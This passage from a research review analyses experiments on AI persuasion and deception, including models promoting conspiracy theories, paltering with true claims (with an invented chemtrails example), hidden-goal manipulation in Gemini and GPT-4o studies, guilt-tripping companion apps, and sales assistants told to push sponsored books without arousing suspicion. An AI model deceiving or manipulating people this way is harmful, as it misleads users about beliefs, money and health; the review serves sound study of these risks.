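Being free to invent claims therefore made the model about 7 points more persuasive when it argued for a conspiracy theory, and little or no more persuasive when it argued against one. The difference between these two effects is 5.4 points, and the published confidence intervals imply a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 9. Comparing the two sides also partly addresses the problem that the second and third experiments used separately recruited samples. If people in the third experiment had been harder to persuade, the debunking effect should have shrunk by a similar amount.

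Some of the drop came from conversations in which the model ended up arguing against the theory, but the model was also less persuasive when it did argue for the theory.

Telling models to fabricate had not made them more persuasive on British political issues, so this result fits the idea that making things up helps a model mainly when it lacks enough true evidence for its side.

It is less clear how the constraint worked. Average accuracy on the false side rose only from 77 to 90, yet the effect on belief fell by more than half. Perhaps a few invented claims had produced much of the original effect. Or the instruction may have changed the model's manner as well as its facts, for example by making it qualify its statements or concede points to the other side. A condition that kept the confident tone but removed the false claims would separate the two effects.

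Costello and colleagues conclude that the model's deception was at least partly "volitional", because when told not to lie it avoided false claims and found other ways to mislead. The results show that many of the falsehoods were avoidable, since the same model produced fewer of them after one additional instruction. They do not establish that the model represented each of those claims as false, because a request for accuracy might also lead it to rely on familiar facts, which are more likely to be correct.

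The researchers present the constraint as a proof of concept. It could protect people from a model that argues for a falsehood by accident or at a user's request, but not from whoever writes the system prompt, since that person can leave the constraint out.

### Misleading people with accurate claims

The constrained model still raised belief in conspiracy theories by 4.8 points, even though its claims were as accurate as the debunking model's. Costello and colleagues attribute this to paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. They describe three ways to do it: emphasising suggestive facts, leaving out necessary context, and placing true claims side by side so that they imply something false.

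An invented argument for the theory about aircraft shows how the three fit together. A model could begin by saying that scientists have proposed spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. It could add that air samples contain aluminium, without mentioning that aluminium is the most common metal in the Earth's crust and so is found in ordinary dust. Then it could say that the US Army released a fluorescent chemical over American cities during the Cold War to study how particles spread, and in the next sentence describe the white trails behind today's airliners. Each statement would pass a fact-check on its own. The false belief comes from the connections between them, which the model leaves the listener to make.

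Accurate conversations could be highly persuasive. In the most accurate quarter of the conversations promoting a conspiracy theory, belief rose by 13.4 points in the first experiment, 9.7 in the second and 8.2 in the third, where the overall average was much lower. These results don't show that a model can promote a false theory just as well when it is accurate, because accuracy varied with the theory under discussion. Some conspiracy theories grew up around real secrets and abuses of power, which give a model more true material to use and may also make the theories easier to believe.

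### Right and wrong answers in a quiz

Costello and colleagues measured belief with a slider and did not reward participants for being right. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, instead used questions with verifiable answers and paid people for correct ones. In their main experiment, 888 people took a quiz of ten questions with two possible answers each. Some worked alone. The others chatted about each question with a partner, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant who earned money by persuading them. For each question, the partner was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Quiz takers knew that the partner might be a person or an AI and that its input might not be helpful.

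A follow-up experiment used DeepSeek v3 and replaced the forecasting questions with questions about finance and conspiracy theories. The table shows the percentage of questions that quiz takers answered correctly.

| Partner | Working alone | Partner argued for the right answer | Partner argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2 | 82.4 | 55.1 |
| Paid humans | 70.2 | 78.0 | 62.4 |
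| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3 | 83.6 | 57.8 |

Whether Claude was more persuasive when arguing for the right answer or the wrong one depends on how persuasion is measured. Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points when it argued for the right answer and lowered it by 15.1 when it argued for the wrong one, so falsehood appears slightly more persuasive. But people working alone already got 70% right, so accuracy could rise by at most 30 points or fall by at most 70. Claude achieved 41% of the possible gain and 22% of the possible loss, so by this measure truth was about twice as persuasive. Measured by odds ratios, the two effects were about equal. The odds of a right answer were 2.36 for people working alone, 4.68 when Claude argued for it and 1.23 when Claude argued against it, so Claude roughly doubled the odds in one case and halved them in the other.

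The choice between these scales depends on why people resisted. Some quiz takers knew the answer, and no argument was likely to move them. Measuring the loss as a share of all right answers counts their resistance as an advantage for truth, even though it came from what they knew and not from the quality of the argument they heard. The odds show a tie between truthful and deceptive persuasion, which is closer to what Costello and colleagues found among people who were unsure. The tie doesn't hold for every model. With DeepSeek, truthful arguments multiplied the odds of a right answer by 1.67, while deceptive ones divided them by 2.23.

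Claude was also more persuasive than the paid humans, particularly when it argued for wrong answers. Quiz takers chose the answer it argued for more often than they did with a human partner, by 3.5 percentage points when that answer was right and 10.3 points when it was wrong. Claude wrote an average of 70 words per question, compared with 14 for humans. In an exploratory analysis, Liu and colleagues linked part of its advantage to words of absolute certainty, such as "completely" and "definitely". People often treat confidence as a sign of knowledge, and the model can sound equally confident about right and wrong answers. But confidence can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek used such words more often than Claude and was less persuasive overall.

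### Whether people can tell true persuasion from false

These results suggest that people mostly cannot tell whether they are being persuaded of something true or false in a single conversation on a subject where they have no firm view. They can tell the difference when they know something about the subject or can judge the same source several times.

The strongest evidence that people cannot tell when a model is deceiving them is how they rated the models before learning of the deception. In the first experiment by Costello and colleagues, participants rated the strength of arguments for a conspiracy theory at 4.11 out of 5 on average, and arguments against one at 3.84. They reported learning more from the promoting model (6.15 against 5.14 out of 10) and found it more collaborative. They considered the two models about equally unbiased, although one made seriously inaccurate claims at twice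 the rate of the other. Trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, by 0.51 points on a seven-point scale after promotion and 0.37 after debunking. Results with the standard model were similar.

These ratings partly reflect the participants' starting position. They had chosen a theory they found somewhat credible, so the promoting model agreed with their suspicion, while the debunking model challenged it. People usually like agreement. A conspiracy theory can also seem more informative than a denial because it offers a story the listener has not heard. But if participants had noticed that the promoting model was inventing evidence, they should not have rated its arguments as stronger just because they were agreeable or new.

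A one-line explanation can mislead people too. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues asked 1,192 Americans to rate news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). Each person then saw an AI verdict, which was wrong about half the time, and could revise the rating. Some people also saw an explanation for the verdict. To produce the deceptive explanations, the researchers had GPT-3, an early language model, complete a sentence that began with the wrong verdict and the word "because". They then selected the explanations for quality.

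A wrong verdict from the AI, with no explanation, raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72. Both groups saw the same verdict, so the comparison isolates the effect of the explanation well. The results also indicate that most of the change in belief came from the verdict, which participants seem to have accepted on the AI's authority.

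The paper's title rests on a weaker comparison. Deceptive explanations changed ratings of false headlines by 0.29 points more than honest ones did, and ratings of true headlines by 0.40 points more, in an analysis that the researchers had not preregistered. Honest explanations had less room to change ratings. Someone who already rates a true headline 4 can move up by only 1 point when the AI confirms it, but can move down by 3 when the AI contradicts it. Deceptive explanations could therefore have produced larger changes even if people found both kinds equally convincing. The trivia items also need caution, because Danry and colleagues list as true the statement that an aeroplane's black box is black, and as deceptive the explanation that it is bright orange, which is its actual colour. The headline results do not depend on that item.

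Participants who did well on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly better at resisting the deceptive verdicts, whether or not those verdicts came with explanations. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline believed it slightly more after a deceptive explanation. But self-rated knowledge is a poor measure of actual knowledge, and overconfident people may be the easiest to mislead.

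Reading the truth first does not fully protect people. In *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), 180 participants read an article and were then assigned to one of five conditions: no further activity, an honest or misleading summary, or a discussion with an honest or misleading chatbot. The misleading chatbot slipped small pieces of misinformation into the discussion. People who read the misleading summary formed more false memories of the article, and those who talked to the misleading chatbot formed significantly more still. Comparing the two chatbots separates the effect of the misinformation from the effect of conversation, but each condition had only about 36 people.

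The advantage of a conversation over a summary may come from the model's ability to reinforce a falsehood in response to what the person says, which a written summary cannot do. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024) describes a related experiment with simulated witness interviews, in which a chatbot planted the false detail that robbers had arrived by car, when they had walked. The chatbot then confirmed the participant's false memory, repeated it and explained why it was important.

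PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* reports that the misleading conditions in the 180-person experiment also made people less confident in their accurate memories. PsyPost notes that the researchers tested memory immediately, and that the article had no particular personal relevance to the participants and was their only source. People who care about a subject and can check other sources have more chances to notice an error.

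The quiz provides the best counterevidence, because people dealt with the same partner ten times. Claude's success in arguing for wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, or 14 points between the first question and the last. Its success in arguing for right answers fell by only 0.45 points per question, which could be due to chance. DeepSeek showed the same pattern, while the paid humans did not become less persuasive, whether they argued for right or wrong answers.

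Liu and colleagues also compared how often quiz takers followed advice depending on whether they had previously stayed at least 80% confident in a right answer while their partner argued for a wrong one. Those who had done so followed Claude's advice 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. For DeepSeek the figures were 57.4% and 67.0%. The comparison was exploratory, and knowledge could account for some of the difference, since people who know more are both more likely to catch an error and less likely to need advice. But the same should be true of people with a human partner, and they followed advice about as often in both cases (59.1% and 60.0%). The models' repetitive style may have contributed to the decline by making their tactics easier to recognise. Repetition alone would presumably have weakened their true arguments as much as their false ones.

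Quiz takers therefore learned to discount an unreliable model, but they had many chances to catch it because it argued for the wrong answer on about half the questions. People would have far fewer chances to catch a model that was accurate nearly all the time and misled them on one important question.

The evidence that people notice bad reasoning is weaker. Danry and colleagues separated explanations that would prove the verdict if true from those that would not. Deceptive explanations of the second kind lowered belief in false headlines by 0.35 points, which the researchers took as a sign that people reject faulty logic. But these explanations also lowered belief in true headlines by an estimated 0.31 points, though this effect was not significant. A deceptive explanation of a true headline is meant to reduce belief, so if people were rejecting the faulty logic, belief should have risen.

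People also respond to being told that they were misled. After the corrective conversation, participants in the first conspiracy experiment believed their theory 5.8 points less than they had at the start, and those in the second believed it 3.2 points less. Conditions for the correction were close to ideal, since it came immediately after the deception and the correcting model had the full transcript. Yet belief fell further, by 12.1 and 12.9 points, among people who had only heard the case against their theory. Some of the first model's influence may therefore have survived the correction, but the experiments were not designed to compare these groups, and the correcting model focused on particular false claims rather than the theory as a whole.

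## Adding emotional and social pressure to a hidden goal

A model can also put emotional and social pressure on people by making them feel guilty or frightened, or by suggesting that everyone sensible already agrees. Human fraudsters rely heavily on such tactics. Testing whether they make a model with a hidden goal more effective takes two arms in which the same model pursues the same goal but is instructed to use these tactics in only one. In the largest such experiment, the instruction more than tripled the rate of manipulative messages but made little detectable difference to most of what people believed or did.

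### One model, three subjects, three countries

Akbulut and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people and also reported results in the model's safety documents. They ran nine experiments, one for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the UK, the US and India).

Participants first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three groups. The first group read one-sided information cards and had no contact with the model. In the finance task, for example, the cards gave three arguments for one fund and three against the other. The second group exchanged at least five messages with Gemini, which had a hidden goal of winning them over to one side and instructions not to deceive them or invent misinformation. The third group talked to Gemini when it had a hidden goal and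 instructions to pursue it with manipulative cues. Comparing the chats with the cards measures how much a persuasive conversation adds to the effect of one-sided written arguments.

The policy questions concerned national issues, such as whether the police should use live facial recognition in public places. In the finance task, people divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one. In the health task, they chose between two supplements for sleep, digestion or inflammation. One supplement was stronger but had a higher risk of side effects.

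The researchers consulted outside experts before choosing the eight cues, which include appeals to guilt and fear, false promises and false urgency. Some cues involve falsehoods as well as pressure. For example, an appeal to fear may rely on an invented danger. The two chat arms therefore differ in honesty as well as emotional tone.

Each participant counted towards one of two measures of belief change. People who already leaned towards the model's side, or were exactly neutral, counted as having strengthened their belief if they moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale. Those who leaned against it counted as having flipped if they crossed the midpoint. Everyone then made two choices, one about their bonus money and one that cost nothing, such as signing a petition or asking to speak to a financial or health adviser.

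### How often the model used the tactics

In the public policy experiments, 30.3% of Gemini's messages contained at least one manipulative cue when its prompt called for them, compared with 8.8% when it had only the hidden goal. The most common cues were appeals to fear, blaming an out-group, and appeals to guilt. The hidden goal alone seems to produce some manipulation. With simulated participants, the cue rate was 1.9% for a model told to help the person decide, 22.3% for one with a hidden goal, and 64.5% for one also instructed to manipulate. Simulated participants evidently drew out more manipulation than real people did, so the order of these rates is more informative than their size.

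The instruction more than tripled the share of the model's messages that contained a cue, from 8.8% in one chat arm to 30.3% in the other. In a conversation with five messages from the model, that is an average increase from about 0.4 messages with a cue to about 1.5, so the instruction added only roughly one manipulative message. If that message had little effect, that wouldn't show that constant pressure also has little effect.

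People hardly noticed the difference. On a five-point scale, they rated the model's perspective as slightly less balanced when it used the tactics (3.50 against 3.70), but they found it almost exactly as helpful and enjoyable. The manipulation might have been subtle, or many of the messages labelled as manipulative might have seemed ordinary to the people who read them. There is some reason to suspect the second, because in a set weighted towards difficult cases, human raters found no cue in about 30% of the messages that the automated judge had labelled as containing one.

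### What the tactics added

The next table gives the percentage of people in each arm who showed each outcome, calculated from the study's published counts and odds ratios. The last column is the instruction effect in percentage points, calculated before rounding.

| Outcome | Cards | Hidden goal | Hidden goal with tactics | Added by the tactics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: strengthened belief | 46.8 | 55.1 | 56.2 | +1.1 |
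| Policy: flipped belief | 31.5 | 45.7 | 49.1 | +3.4 |
| Policy: signed petition | 33.6 | 38.8 | 40.3 | +1.6 |
| Policy: donated | 12.1 | 14.6 | 14.7 | +0.1 |
| Finance: strengthened belief | 16.8 | 41.7 | 49.1 | +7.4 |
| Finance: flipped belief | 35.2 | 62.3 | 65.1 | +2.8 |
| Finance: asked for an adviser | 17.0 | 19.2 | 19.7 | +0.5 |
| Finance: invested bonus | 52.1 | 59.9 | 62.3 | +2.4 |
| Health: strengthened belief | 57.7 | 50.0 | 58.7 | +8.7 |
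| Health: flipped belief | 46.3 | 40.7 | 55.1 | +14.4 |
| Health: asked for an adviser | 20.4 | 21.1 | 21.4 | +0.3 |
| Health: paid for a trial | 9.7 | 9.9 | 11.0 | +1.1 |

The two chat arms differed significantly on only three of the twelve outcomes: strengthened belief in finance, and both measures of belief in health. None of the six choices differed significantly.

The largest difference was in the proportion of people who changed their preferred supplement. With the tactics, 271 people flipped and 221 did not. Without them, 197 flipped and 287 did not. The odds ratio between the two chat arms is

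(271 / 221) ÷ (197 / 287) = 1.23 ÷ 0.69 = 1.79

with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.4 to 2.3. As a check, dividing the published odds ratio for the manipulative arm against the cards (1.42) by the one for the milder arm (0.79) gives 1.80. The tactics clearly increased the effect of the conversation here.

But the apparent effect of emotional pressure occurred in the health task, where Gemini was unusually bad at persuading people when given only a hidden goal. It was significantly less likely than the cards to strengthen people's preference for a supplement. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's built-in safeguards on health kept it close to the information in its instructions and made the conversation dull. Participants' ratings fit this explanation. They rated the model with only a hidden goal 2.78 out of 5 for being knowledgeable and 4.25 for being repetitive in the health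 task, compared with 4.32 and 3.22 in the policy task. When the model was also instructed to manipulate, its health ratings were 3.32 for being knowledgeable and 3.98 for being repetitive. Some of the apparent effect of emotional pressure may therefore come from the model giving more information and repeating itself less.

The model may have had more material because it was making things up. Participants saw only a few sentences about each invented fund or supplement, so an honest advocate would soon have run out of things to say. The paper describes the rule against inventing misinformation only for the milder arm. If the other prompt had no such rule, the model could have made up users, trials or risks. This would match the results on conspiracy theories, where being free to invent claims helped the model most when too few true ones supported its side. Fact-checking the health and finance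 conversations would show whether the model invented claims there too.

The researchers also counted cues only in the policy conversations, because that was where they had validated the automated judge. Policy is therefore the only subject where the model is known to have become more manipulative, and none of the outcomes differed significantly there. The researchers did not count how often the model used each tactic in the two subjects where beliefs did differ, so it is hard to attribute the three exceptions to guilt, fear or any other cue.

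The tactics may still have some effect, even though nine outcomes showed no significant difference. All twelve differences in the table are positive, though some are tiny and several come from the same people. Averaged over the three choices that involved money, with equal weight for each subject, the tactics raised the share of people who spent their bonus by 1.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.6 to 3.1. By the same average, the milder chat raised that share by 3.5 points compared with the cards. The experiments make a large extra effect on spending unlikely for this model and this amount of pressure, but a small one is still possible and could matter to a company with millions of customers.

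### Why fear and guilt went with less change

Akbulut and colleagues also looked at whether people whose conversations contained a particular cue changed more than others. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in beliefs and behaviour, while blaming an out-group and raising doubts about people and institutions were associated with more change in beliefs.

The experiment doesn't establish that fear and guilt backfire, because the researchers randomised the prompt, not the individual cues. The model decided when to use each cue as it responded to the person, so it may have made guilt appeals because someone was already resisting. Fear and guilt may still backfire, since people resent being frightened or scolded. In Anthropic's test of written arguments, emotional rhetoric persuaded less well than logic and evidence.

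An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose that fear appeals have no effect, and that 200 people talk to a model. Half are open-minded, and 60% of them change their view whatever the model says. The other half are stubborn, and 20% of them change theirs. The model uses fear on 20 of the open-minded people and 60 of the stubborn ones, because the stubborn ones keep objecting.

| | Heard a fear appeal | Did not |
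|---|---|---|
| Open-minded people who changed | 12 of 20 | 48 of 80 |
| Stubborn people who changed | 12 of 60 | 8 of 40 |
| Total | 24 of 80 (30%) | 56 of 120 (47%) |

Fear appears to cut the model's success by 17 percentage points, although it has no effect. If the model had used fear mainly on people who were already wavering, fear would instead appear to increase its success.

The positive correlations have the same weakness. A participant who complains about politicians gives the model an opening to blame them, and may have been ready to agree with it anyway. The topic can also create a correlation, because the policies that lend themselves to talk of corrupt institutions may also be the ones on which opinions are easiest to change. The researchers describe these correlations as exploratory and did not correct for the number they tested. Disagreement about what counts as a cue adds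 noise. When experts labelled a small sample of the difficult messages, their agreement with the automated judge was 0.15 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and their agreement with ordinary raters was slightly below zero.

Randomising the cues would show what effect they have. One prompt could instruct the model to use guilt, and another could instruct it to send the same number of messages without guilt. The model would also have to use the cue at a fixed point in the conversation, before the person's replies showed how stubborn they were.

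### Differences between countries

Indian participants differed from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. They were more likely to sign petitions, donate, ask for a health adviser and pay for a supplement, though their beliefs on policy and health were less likely to strengthen. British and American participants differed significantly from each other on only 5 of the 12 outcomes. Americans, for example, were more likely to donate to a policy campaign.

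These comparisons combine all three arms, including people who only read cards. They show that the countries differ in how often people change their minds or spend money after reading or hearing a one-sided case, but not whether manipulation works better in one country than in another. Testing that would require comparing the gap between the two chat arms across countries. The materials also varied, since Indian participants considered Indian policies and funds. Akbulut and colleagues sensibly conclude that a result from one country may not hold elsewhere, but how much the effect of manipulative tactics varies between countries remains unknown.

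### A manipulative agent with and without a list of tactics

The other experiment that compares a hidden goal with and without added pressure is much smaller. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 people discussed either purchases or emotional problems with one of three versions of GPT-4o. The neutral agent tried to help. The manipulative agent had a hidden goal of steering people towards a particular harmful option. The strategy-enhanced agent had the same goal plus a list of manipulation strategies from psychology and the social sciences.

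Each participant worked through three invented scenarios. In one, a user wanted a fitness tracker and had four options: one that met the user's needs within budget, a suspiciously attractive product on pre-order, an overpriced one with unnecessary features, and a cheap one with a costly subscription. The emotional scenarios offered one constructive way of coping with a problem and three harmful ones: avoiding the problem, venting without reflection, and self-blame. Participants rated all four options before and after talking to the agent for at least ten turns.

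The researchers counted a harmful shift when someone moved from the best option to a harmful one, or from one harmful option to another.

| | Neutral agent | Manipulative agent | Manipulative agent with a list of strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful shifts, purchases | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Harmful shifts, emotional problems | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |

The paper's abstract gives different purchase figures, 35.8% for the neutral agent and 62.3% for the manipulative one. The figures in the table come from the results section and match the effect size reported there.

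The neutral agent moved 31.7% of purchase decisions towards the best option, compared with about 5% for each manipulative agent. This gap overstates the effect of manipulation because the neutral agent was meant to help people choose well, so the gap includes the benefit of its help as well as the harm from manipulation.

The two manipulative agents were almost equally effective, and Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough to cause harm without sophisticated tactics. Their data are too imprecise to support the second half of that conclusion. With about 39 people per arm in each subject, and three decisions per person, each percentage rests on roughly 115 decisions. If we treat the decisions as independent, the standard error of the difference between the two agents on purchases is

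√(0.614 × 0.386 / 115 + 0.596 × 0.404 / 115) ≈ 0.064

or 6.4 percentage points. The list of strategies lowered harmful shifts by 1.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −14 to +11. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true one was about 18 points or more. In reality it was even less sensitive, because three decisions by the same person are not independent. The researchers' own power calculation treated them as if they were. Detecting a difference of 5 points would take around 1,500 independent decisions per arm.

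The experiment could therefore easily have missed an effect as large as the significant ones in the Gemini experiments, which ranged from 7 to 14 points. In the ratings, the list seemed to help the agent promote its harmful option in the purchase scenarios but hinder it in the emotional ones. Chance often produces patterns like this in small samples.

The agent without the list also had more than a hidden goal. Its prompt awarded it points for steering people to harmful options. It also received each participant's personality scores and instructions to consider the vulnerabilities associated with those traits before choosing a strategy. The comparison therefore tests whether a list of techniques helps a model that is already trying to manipulate someone. A capable model may not need the list, because its training data includes a great deal about manipulation.

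The list also led to little of the pressure usually associated with manipulation. The agent favoured strategies that make people feel good. The most common, which the researchers call pleasure induction, appeared in 45.8% of its responses on emotional problems and 29.8% of those on purchases. Guilt appeared in 5.1% and 2.4%, respectively. False urgency appeared in 3.0% of the purchase responses and almost none of the emotional ones. Favouring flattery makes sense if it is more persuasive than guilt, but the experiment provides little evidence about guilt because the agent used it so rarely.

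The list may even have made the agent easier to detect. When asked for their overall impressions after the purchase scenarios, 28.9% of people who had talked to the agent with the list (about 11 people) mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13.2% (about 5) for the manipulative agent without it and none for the neutral agent. With so few people, the difference between the two manipulative agents could be chance. Most people who had talked to either manipulative agent still considered it helpful.

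Both this experiment and the one on Gemini show that a model with a hidden goal can influence people. Neither included an arm in which the model announced its goal, so they can't show how much of the influence came from hiding it. A model that openly argued for the same fund or fitness tracker might have influenced people as much.

### Testing tactics one at a time

An experiment that prompts a model to use eight tactics together measures their combined effect. If guilt repels people and an out-group to blame attracts them, the two effects could cancel out. Separating the effects requires randomising each tactic.

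In *When LLMs Manipulate* (Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues, 2026), 120 people each completed twelve tasks in which they read a model's advice and accepted or rejected it. The advice was either neutral or framed with an appeal to authority, emotional urgency, social proof (the suggestion that most people agree) or altruism. The researchers generated the wording in advance at three levels of intensity. On a vulnerability score from 0 to 1, authority averaged 0.58, urgency 0.53, social proof 0.49, altruism 0.46 and neutral advice 0.22.

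This ranking is hard to interpret because of how the researchers built the score:

score = α₁ × compliance + α₂ × (1 − trust) + α₃ × emotional reactivity

where the α's are weights. Losing trust in the AI raises the score, and so does an emotional reaction. Suppose the three weights are equal. Someone who calmly follows the advice, with trust at 0.5, scores (1 + 0.5 + 0) / 3 = 0.50. Someone who recognises the manipulation, rejects the advice angrily and loses all trust scores (0 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 0.67. The person who resisted counts as more vulnerable. A high score for authority might therefore mean that people obeyed it, or that it annoyed them. The share of people who followed the advice under each framing would resolve this, but Asif and colleagues do not report it.

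Some of the statistics are also inconsistent. The reported test result, F(4, 476) = 28.41, implies that framing explains about 19% of the relevant variation in the score:

(28.41 × 4) / (28.41 × 4 + 476) ≈ 0.19

The paper gives 41%. It also reports the correlation between manipulation intensity and the score as 0.71 in one place and 0.90 in another. The study is weak evidence that framing affects how people react to advice, and it does not establish which tactic is most persuasive.

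A better randomised comparison comes from companion apps, chatbots that people use for friendship or romance. Their makers have a commercial reason to keep people talking. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), GPT-4o played a user who chatted briefly on six popular apps and then said goodbye. In five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies contained emotional manipulation. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, produced none. The audit cannot show whether the companies instructed their models to do this or the models learned it in training.

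To measure the effect of such replies, the researchers had 1,161 American adults talk to a GPT-4 companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. They randomly assigned each person one of six prewritten replies, and the person could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. Because the model did not choose the tactic, a user's stubbornness could not affect which one they received, which removes the problem with the fear and guilt correlations.

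| Reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| A polite farewell | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
| A plea not to abandon a companion who needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.93 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving so soon | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
| A complaint that the user has not given an answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
| A role-played attempt to hold the user back by the arm | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
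| A hint that the companion has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.60 |

All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the polite farewell, and each difference was significant. But the polite farewell closed the conversation while the other replies invited a response, so an ordinary friendly question might have kept people for a while too. A neutral reply that left the conversation open would have been a better control.

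Comparing the manipulative replies with each other avoids much of this problem, since all of them gave people something to respond to. The hint that made people curious, the gentlest of the five, had by far the most effect, and the plea that came closest to a guilt trip had the least. The result for the plea agrees with the negative correlation for guilt in the Gemini conversations, although the outcome here was time spent talking, not a change of belief. Since a single sentence represented each tactic, the ranking might change with different wording.

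People's reported curiosity statistically accounted for the effect of the hint, and their reported anger accounted for some of the extra messages after all five replies. Guilt accounted for none of the effects. De Freitas and colleagues had expected this, because people have little reason to feel guilty about leaving a companion they met 15 minutes earlier. Someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year might react very differently. The emotions were not randomised, so this analysis is less secure than the comparison of the replies.

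A longer conversation also did not always mean that the chatbot had succeeded. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had sent at least one more message, and in 75.4% of them the person said again that they wanted to leave. Many were being polite. Others objected, especially to the role-played restraint, which drew a negative reaction from about a third of those who replied to it. A count of extra messages therefore includes complaints as well as renewed interest. In a later experiment, the manipulative replies also made people more inclined to stop using the app and to criticise it to others, and the needy and coercive replies had the largest effect.

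## Giving the model a role: salesperson, partisan or fraudster

In the experiments on emotional pressure, the researchers chose the tactics. When researchers give the model a role instead, it chooses its own tactics, and they learn which ones it used only by reading the conversations afterwards.

A role is probably closer to the prompt a shop or political campaign would write than a list of tactics is, but it can give the model a goal, a way of speaking and something to hide all at once. Researchers therefore have to choose what the model does in the comparison arm. Comparing a dishonest salesperson with an honest one measures the effect of dishonesty, while comparing the dishonest salesperson with an assistant that has nothing to sell measures the effect of the whole role.

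### A shopping assistant with something to sell

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 American e-book readers choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. The researchers randomly chose a fifth of the books each person saw to treat as sponsored, so the sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the others. Some people used an ordinary search page. The rest talked to a shopping assistant running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

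In three of the five arms, the prompt gave the assistant the role of a salesperson without using that word. The model's instructions were to push people strongly towards the sponsored books and to work out for itself which strategies would succeed.

| Arm | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books listed first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Neutral assistant, sponsored books shown first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
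| Selling assistant, sponsorship hidden | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Selling assistant, sponsorship labelled | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Selling assistant, sponsorship hidden, told to avoid suspicion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score is an average across participants. Each person's score is the share of the books they named as favoured that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias. Only 22.3% of people who talked to the first selling assistant reported any bias, but those who did usually named sponsored books.

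The experiment can measure the effect of the instruction to sell because it included a neutral assistant for comparison. This assistant used the same five models and interface and showed the sponsored books in the same position, but it was not told to promote them. Instructing the assistant to sell raised the share of people who chose a sponsored book by 34.4 percentage points (95% interval 25.4 to 43.3, corrected for multiple comparisons). The neutral assistant also displayed the catalogue's descriptions, while the selling assistants wrote their own. This difference probably matters little, because sponsorship was random and there is no reason to expect a model with nothing to sell to describe the sponsored books more attractively.

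The neutral assistant wasn't selling anything, so the 34-point difference combines the effect of selling with the effect of doing it secretly. The labelled arm helps to separate the two, which was not possible in the earlier experiments on hidden goals. In this arm, the researchers warned people that the chatbot would promote some products and marked those products as sponsored. The share choosing a sponsored book was 5.7 points lower than when the sponsorship was hidden, but the difference was not significant. Without the correction for multiple comparisons, the 95% interval for the effect of hiding the sponsorship runs from about −1 to 13 points. Most of the effect came from the selling, though secrecy may have contributed something.

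That comparison calls for caution for two reasons. The researchers recruited people for the labelled arm about two weeks after those for the first selling arm, so they did not assign people to the two arms at random. Many people also seem not to have connected the label with the assistant's enthusiasm, since the detection score was only 35.1% even with the answer on the screen. A disclosure that people understood might have protected them better.

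### The methods the models chose

Salvi and colleagues had three language models look for eleven sales strategies in the assistants' book descriptions, and counted a strategy only when all three agreed. In the first selling arm, the assistants used superlatives or emotional language for sponsored books 96 percentage points more often than for other books. They tied sponsored books to the person's tastes 65 points more often. They were also 43 points more likely to make plausible claims about a sponsored book's reputation that had no support in the catalogue. Claims that contradicted the catalogue were rare, with a difference of 3 points.

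The assistants also talked down the alternatives, attaching warnings or reservations to other books 55 points more often than to sponsored ones and describing them in flat, minimal language 42 points more often. These two tactics predicted the choice of a sponsored book better than any form of praise did. None of the eight manipulative cues in the Gemini experiments covers a dull description of a rival product, and a researcher listing tactics might not think of it. However, the researchers didn't control when the models used each strategy, so these correlations have the same weakness as the ones for fear and guilt.

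The last arm added an instruction to sell without arousing suspicion, partly by keeping the descriptions of all the books at a similar length. The assistants became much gentler, with the gap in flat descriptions shrinking from 42 points to 8 and the gap in personal appeals from 65 to 33. The detection score fell by almost half. Participants chose sponsored books 20.5 points less often than in the first selling arm, and 14.8 points less often than in the labelled arm, whose participants were recruited at the same time. The more deceptive instruction therefore made the models less persuasive, probably because their most effective methods were also the easiest to notice. Participants still chose sponsored books 13.8 points more often with the cautious assistant than with the neutral one.

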